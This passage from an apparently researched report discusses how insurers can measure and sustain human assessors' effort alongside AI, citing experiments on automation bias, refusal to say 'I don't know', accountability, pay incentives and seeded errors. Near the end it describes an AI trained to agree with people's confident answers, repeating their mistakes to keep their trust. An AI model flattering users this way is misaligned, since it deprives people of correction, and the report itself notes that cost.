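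Small differences in method can also reverse a comparison, as Shi and colleagues found in their own data. For one set of factual questions, they at first had about seven answers per item from people working alone and three from people with help. A vote among seven is usually more accurate than a vote among three, so the help looked worse than it was. On the questions about cultures, their software had discarded 25.8 per cent of unaided answers because of how people typed them, but almost none of the answers from people given subtasks. They corrected both mistakes. An insurer would make the first mistake if two assessors discussed each difficult claim before the handover and only one decided it afterwards.

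### People who stop saying "I don't know"

An assessor who cannot settle a claim should ask for more evidence or refer it to a colleague. The insurer can count how often assessors do this, and a sharp drop after they get access to an AI may be a warning.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In one experiment, 44 per cent of responses from people without AI amounted to "I don't know", compared with 3 per cent of responses from people who could ask the AI.

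Other experiments added payments. Participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything for "I don't know". These results come from the third study, whose 843 participants saw a reminder of the payments with every question.

| | "I don't know" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% |
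| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% |

With payments, people asked the AI for help on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They gave more correct answers and said "I don't know" slightly more often. But they still answered far too readily, losing about six cents a question on average, while people without the AI lost about half a cent. Contrary to their prediction, Marcoccia and colleagues found no sign that AI advice weakened the effect of the payments on "I don't know" answers. The results were much the same in another study where the advice appeared automatically.

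People with the AI were also more confident. Without payments, they rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without the AI.

The advice in these experiments was deliberately wrong, so they don't show how often people would admit ignorance with an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, a drop in referrals might be an improvement. To find out, the insurer should record "I don't know" as a separate outcome and check whether assessors correctly decide the claims they no longer refer. If referrals were counted as errors, guessing would look no worse than admitting ignorance.

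### Time, activity, confidence and overrides

Checking decisions against the right answers takes a lot of work, so managers will be tempted to use signals that software collects automatically. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals with people's success at finding deliberately planted errors. In the study, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent, which sometimes produced a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks.

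| Average | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Confidence in the first round (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the second round (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |

Time looks like the best of these signals, but people who found a defect also spent time fixing it. A sudden drop in the time an assessor spends on similar claims is still worth investigating. A normal time is less informative, since people in the circuit-board experiment missed more defects even though they spent no less time searching. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, three people with subtasks took 57 to 347 seconds and all got the answer wrong, while three people working alone took 27 to 80 seconds and all got it right.

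Screen activity can mislead in the opposite direction. The people who fixed defects paused more, perhaps to read or think, so a manager who rewarded constant activity might discourage careful reading. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish these people from those who missed defects, and eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signals either. Counting checks would not help much. People did at least one more check than the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35, and in five of those they failed to recognise it.

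Confidence ratings were almost no help in spotting missed defects. People who missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Thoroughness ratings were more useful, but only for comparing ratings from the same person. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on average when they fixed the defect. But finding the defect may have made them feel thorough, and staff would have a reason to inflate their ratings if managers used these to judge performance.

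Overrides can be counted only where people review the AI's answers, and the count alone is a poor measure of how well they review. Suppose two people each check 1,000 AI decisions, 50 of them wrong, and each overrides 50. One corrects 40 errors and changes ten correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving 980 right. The other corrects five errors and makes 45 correct decisions wrong, leaving 910 right. The insurer therefore needs to know both the share of the AI's errors that people overrule and the share of its correct answers that they overrule.

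A record that a person made the decision is even weaker evidence. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's whole profile but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. Both would appear in the log as human decisions.

### Planting cases with known answers

Seeded errors directly test whether people notice what they should, and are most useful when real errors are rare. At ACC's rate of about one wrong acceptance every eight weeks, staff would take about 18 years to see 118. If ACC added five bad claims to the sample each week, they would see 118 in about 24 weeks.

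In a strictly divided team, the insurer would plant claims with known answers among the assessor's difficult ones. The planted claims should be ones the AI would have left to a person, or they will stand out. Some should be sound claims that look doubtful, because otherwise an assessor could pass the check by refusing everything. Someone has to remove the planted claims before the insurer pays them or writes to a claimant.

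Planted claims must be about equally hard in each period. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in another, so a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different result. A planted claim also tests only for problems that someone at the insurer has thought of.

In a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, reported in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. An organisation that plants errors to test whether staff catch its AI's mistakes should therefore present them as the AI's work.

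Catching one error may put people on their guard for the next, which helps raise attention but distorts any measurement of their ordinary attention. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is a rough guide at best. An insurer that wants to measure ordinary attention should space planted claims widely and irregularly, and should not reveal each result straight away.

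## Ways to keep people engaged in their own tasks

If an insurer's checks show that its assessor now gets 70 per cent of the difficult claims right instead of 85, the best remedy depends on the cause. An assessor who believes that nobody looks at the work needs a different remedy from one who has forgotten how to read a medical report. The insurer would also have little evidence for choosing a remedy. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* notes that few recent studies have looked for ways to reduce people's bias towards automated answers, and that earlier attempts had limited or mixed success. Most of this research concerns people who use an AI's advice, not people who handle their own cases.

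### Making each person's work visible

People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their contribution, so the first step is to report each person's work separately. The insurer could regularly show each assessor their accuracy on retained claims only, next to their own baseline. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared a job did as well as people working alone when they expected individual feedback, although they were watching a machine, not assessing claims. The main drawback is the checking time, which is 39 hours a round for one assessor and 390 for a team of ten.

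A manager can go further and make people accountable, so that they expect to have to explain their decisions. Much of the research on this uses a flight simulation, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*. In one study, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while responding to events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Over eight flights there were 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

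Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate. Overtrust doesn't explain this well, because they thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent.

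The joystick task is especially relevant to a divided team because students in both groups did it without help from the aid. Neither their performance on it nor the effort they reported differed significantly between the groups. Having the aid did not make students noticeably careless about their own task or free them to do it better.

Skitka and colleagues (2000) then tested accountability in *Accountability and automation bias*. People held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of these two kinds. Parasuraman and Manzey did not consider the result conclusive, and other studies have had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students performed a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students made more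 errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were held accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Students and pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, according to their 1996 paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that a manager can produce the same effect by demanding explanations.

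All of these studies measured how well people used or checked a machine's output. The closest test on a divided task is *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins. They had 40 people coordinate with an AI agent to manage resources, and told half to expect to justify their strategy. Those people shared more, but sharing more with a partner is different from working harder on one's own part.

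### Judging results or procedures

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz favour managers holding assessors accountable for results. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants who took on roles in service jobs. In one, participants managed a clothing shop's social media campaign, for which an AI had written the posts. They knew each post should give the opening hours and mention a collection service and free shipping on orders over $50. Some also learned they would have to verify the posts thoroughly and justify their work to a manager. People with less accountability were more complacent, and so more likely to approve posts with mistakes.

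In a later experiment about a warranty claim, complacency increased people's acceptance of the AI's errors less when the company judged them on outcomes than when it judged them on following procedures. Le and Kunz suggest that people who have completed every required step may feel they have checked the answer when they have not. However, participants were playing a role and had no real customer or job to lose.

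One argument for judging people on their procedures rather than their results is that results depend partly on luck. Suppose a manager compares two assessors on 20 difficult claims each. In the long run, the careful assessor gets 85 per cent right and the careless one gets 70 per cent. The careless assessor will still do at least as well as the careful one about one time in six. The manager can also check straight away whether an assessor requested the medical records, without waiting for the right answer to emerge. Outside AI, Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* leaves open whether judging procedures or judging results leads to better judgements, and whether the answer depends on the type of decision.

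An insurer can do some of each. Senior staff already have to re-decide a sample of claims to measure accuracy. They could ask the assessor to explain any decisions they disagree with, and base any judgement of performance on several months of results.

### Paying for independent judgement

Pay can make careful work worthwhile even for someone who doesn't mind what the manager thinks. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who sees an AI's answer and can either accept it or work out the case independently. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one incurs a penalty β, and working out the case costs effort λ. A person who weighs these up will accept the AI's answer if

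P_AI ≥ P_person − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_person are the chances that each is right. If the reward and the penalty are both $1 and the effort is worth 20 cents, the last term is 0.10. Someone with an 85 per cent chance of being right will then accept any answer from an AI with at least a 75 per cent chance. They may know exactly how reliable the AI is, and still not think ten percentage points worth the trouble. An extra bonus of λ / P_person for each correct independent answer, here about 24 cents, removes this bias.

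Whether it needs removing depends on the organisation. The condition is the same as the insurer's routing rule with c set to 0.10, so an insurer that had chosen that value would want the AI's answer in these cases. The bonus makes sense when a wrong decision costs the insurer or the claimant much more than it costs the person who made it.

Holstein and colleagues tested three pay schemes on 180 people, 60 per scheme. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves with the answer hidden.

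| | 6p per correct answer | 3p, plus 3p if independent | 3p, plus 6p if independent and the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

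The bonus for any independent answer mostly led people to answer just to collect it. Some may have really agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they had chosen to answer only for the money. The targeted bonus worked better because it paid for effort where the AI was likely to be wrong.

The evidence that the intervention improved accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. The overall gain is 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people in each group would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04, apparently because their weighting method treats the sample as much larger than it was. Even the gain of 0.25 standard deviations on images where people usually beat the AI would normally not be statistically significant. The drop in outright acceptance is so large that it would easily be significant at the true sample size.

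People on the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and worked more slowly. They gave roughly 15.4 correct answers in five minutes (images completed multiplied by accuracy), compared with 16.3 for people without a bonus.

This experiment was about AI advice. Retained claims come with no AI answer to accept, so an ordinary bonus for correct decisions should have the same effect there without the rising cost that Bastani and Cachon describe.

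### Answering before the AI does

An AI's answer can be hard to ignore once a person has seen it. BrainFacts describes a study in which wrong AI results cut the accuracy of radiologists with little or moderate experience from around 80 per cent to about 22 per cent. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from nearly 80 per cent to 45 per cent.

One way to keep people engaged is to ask for their answer before showing them the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature meant to make people think before they rely on an AI. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who concluded in 2021 that such features can reduce overreliance. Asking first also provides the before-and-after record that Liu recommends, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this record can't show whether people rely on the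 AI when they agree with it from the start.

The insurer could use this on the 300 difficult claims. If the assessor's errors and the AI's are independent, they will disagree on about 129 claims, with the AI right on 27 and the assessor right on 102. Reopening all 129 would take 43 hours at 20 minutes each and could correct at most 27 decisions. The assessor might also take less care over the first answer, knowing that the AI would give a second opinion.

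Withholding the AI's output avoids that problem but leaves the 27 uncorrected. Unlike most of these remedies, it has some direct evidence from retained cases. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, when the AI had already decided the cases it was confident about, hiding its predictions on the rest barely changed accuracy. But withholding works only if the assessor doesn't ask a chatbot instead.

### Telling people why they have the case

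Some assessors read a file less carefully because they think the AI has already screened it. The insurer could attach a short note to each claim, such as "The system has had fewer than 30 claims with this diagnosis. It has not checked whether the accident could have caused the injury." These notes take little work to write if the system records why it passed each claim on. But a badly worded note could bias the decision, as ACC's question to its clinical advisers might have.

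The closest test is the image experiment by Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, in which knowing that an AI had chosen the images made no clear difference. But the researchers did not explain why each image was chosen, so it is unknown whether giving reasons would help.

Telling people that nobody will check their decisions is riskier. It should help assessors who expect a colleague to catch any mistakes, because it could make them feel responsible. But it could make others feel unobserved. In a summary of their experiments, Kunz and Le report that people who know nobody will check their work are more likely to accept AI output blindly.

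The two effects depend on different kinds of checking, so the insurer can address both by telling assessors which checks to expect. It could say that nobody will correct a decision before it reaches the claimant, but that senior staff will review a sample of decisions each month and ask assessors about some of them. Kunz and Le's results come from people reviewing AI output, so an assessor with a difficult claim may respond differently.

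### Planting errors to keep people alert

Seeded errors can keep people attentive as well as test them, because they give people who check a reliable AI more to find.

In the earlier pay example, the AI had a 1 per cent error rate, and the employer had to offer a $200 bonus per correct answer, or about $199,000 to catch five errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose the employer adds 100 planted errors that look like real ones. The employee then faces 110 errors in 1,100 cases, or 10 per cent, so a $20 bonus is enough. The employer pays about $20,900 in total to catch the same five real errors. But the employee has to check 100 more cases, which someone has to create and later remove.

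Critics object that planted errors don't cure complacency, because the errors get people to watch a reliable system more closely only by making it seem less reliable. People who underestimate the AI might also start overruling its correct answers.

This objection is strongest when the employer keeps the practice secret. If employees know that most of the errors they find are planted, they can judge the AI accurately and still have a reason to look for errors. Relying on doubt alone also looks risky, since Skitka's students underestimated the aid's reliability and still missed far more events than students without it.

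This objection largely disappears in a strictly divided team, because the insurer would plant claims with known answers among the assessor's own, and these give no information about the AI's reliability. They would work instead by showing the assessor that somebody evaluates decisions on difficult claims. Nobody has tested whether this raises effort on the tasks people keep. The evidence is thin even for checking AI output. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught more hidden defects straight after an obvious failure, but the effect seemed to fade after one correct task.

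### Taking turns at routine work

None of this helps an assessor who is trying hard but has lost the skill. Bainbridge argued that skills fade without use, so it may help to give people back some of the machine's work. An assessor who regularly sees ordinary claims should also find it easier to notice unusual ones.

Rotation means giving some cases to the weaker party. If the assessor decides 70 of the 700 routine claims, at 85 per cent accuracy instead of the AI's 95, the team can expect seven more errors. To offset them, the practice would have to raise the assessor's accuracy on the 300 difficult claims by about 2.3 percentage points, before counting the extra time. The insurer could avoid the errors by using the AI's decisions and having the assessor decide the same claims only for practice and feedback, but people may not try very hard on a decision that has no effect.

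Kunz and Le suggest another kind of rotation, in which staff take turns overseeing the AI. This shares a dull job among more people but does little for anyone's skill at deciding claims. The arguments for both kinds of rotation rest on reasoning about skill and attention, not on experiments comparing rotating teams with fixed ones.

### An AI that people will listen to

Many of these remedies make people less inclined to follow an AI, which can go too far, because a team also does worse when people reject good advice. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, argue that training an AI to complement people can itself lead them to reject good advice. Such an AI concentrates on the cases people find hard and may do badly on those they find easy. When it contradicts people on a case they feel sure about, they lose trust in it and then ignore it on the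 hard cases where it could have helped. An AI trained to agree with people keeps their trust but also repeats their mistakes.

In their model, people follow their own judgement when they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with probability r, which equals the share of confident cases on which the AI agrees with them. On the unsure cases,

team accuracy = r × AI's accuracy + (1 − r) × person's accuracy

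Suppose a person is right on 60 per cent of the cases they are unsure about. These invented figures show the problem:

| | Agreement on confident cases (r) | AI's accuracy on unsure cases | Team's accuracy on unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trained to complement | 60% | 90% | 78.0% |
| AI trained to agree | 95% | 65% | 64.8% |
| One of each, used where it fits | 95% | 90% | 88.5% |

The last row is Amin, Yin and Khanna's solution. They train one model to match people's answers where people are confident, and another to give correct answers where people are unsure. Because a person's confidence is hard to measure, the system shows the recommendation of whichever model is more confident in its own answer. They prove that this comes close to a perfect choice between the models if each model's confidence is well calibrated and tends to be higher on the cases it was trained for. The advantage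 over a single model is largest when people are usually right where they feel confident, both kinds of case are common, and the two kinds call for very different models.

An experiment tested the idea on images of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. People working alone were right 65.1 per cent of the time.

| | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
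| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| AI trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| AI trained to complement | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single AI trained for team performance | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The two models together improved the team's accuracy by six percentage points over the standard AI. The paper reports this as a gain of up to 9 per cent, relative to the baseline of 69.1. But the two models alone did better still, by 7.5 points, so this was not complementary team performance. The researchers had also stopped training the AI systems early to leave room for people to contribute.

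The researchers simulated the human decisions in these teams, using data from a pilot study for accuracy and confidence and the model's own formula for trust. The results therefore cannot show whether agreement earns trust this way. The model also assumes that people ignore the AI whenever they are confident, so in the simulation, agreeing with their confident mistakes does no harm. Real people sometimes reconsider when an AI disagrees, and a system designed to agree with them would take that chance away.

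This tension matters mainly when the assessor and the AI work on the same cases, because an assessor who never sees the AI's answers has no advice to distrust. In a team that divides the work, the equivalent problem would be an assessor who distrusts the AI's part and spends time redoing it.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

The insurer should rule out harder claims and heavier workloads before assuming anyone has stopped trying. The remedies below are starting points, and the insurer should repeat the same check after introducing any of them.

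| Sign of trouble | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on ordinary retained claims but not in solo batches | Less effort, or too little time | Check the workload, then report each assessor's own results and ask for explanations |
| Accuracy falls in both, on claims of the same difficulty | Lost skill | Practice with feedback, including some routine claims |
| Accuracy rises where the AI is right and falls where it is wrong | Copying from a chatbot | Ask for the assessor's own answer and reasons before any AI use |
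| Assessors miss problems that the AI does not look for | Belief that the AI has screened the claim | Say why the claim reached them and what the AI did not check |
| Assessors refuse more sound claims when in doubt | Belief that complaints will correct mistakes | Say that nobody corrects decisions before they take effect, and review a sample of refusals |
| "I don't know" and referrals drop while errors rise | An AI's answer hides the person's own doubt | Withhold the AI's answer and make referral an acceptable result |
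| Checkers miss planted errors in the AI's work | Real errors are too rare to hold attention | Plant errors openly and regularly, or stop the check if the AI is reliable enough |
| Assessors earn their bonus while their own accuracy falls | The bonus depends on the team's total | Pay for correct decisions on retained claims |
| People often overrule correct AI answers | Overconfidence or distrust | Show them how their past overrides turned out |
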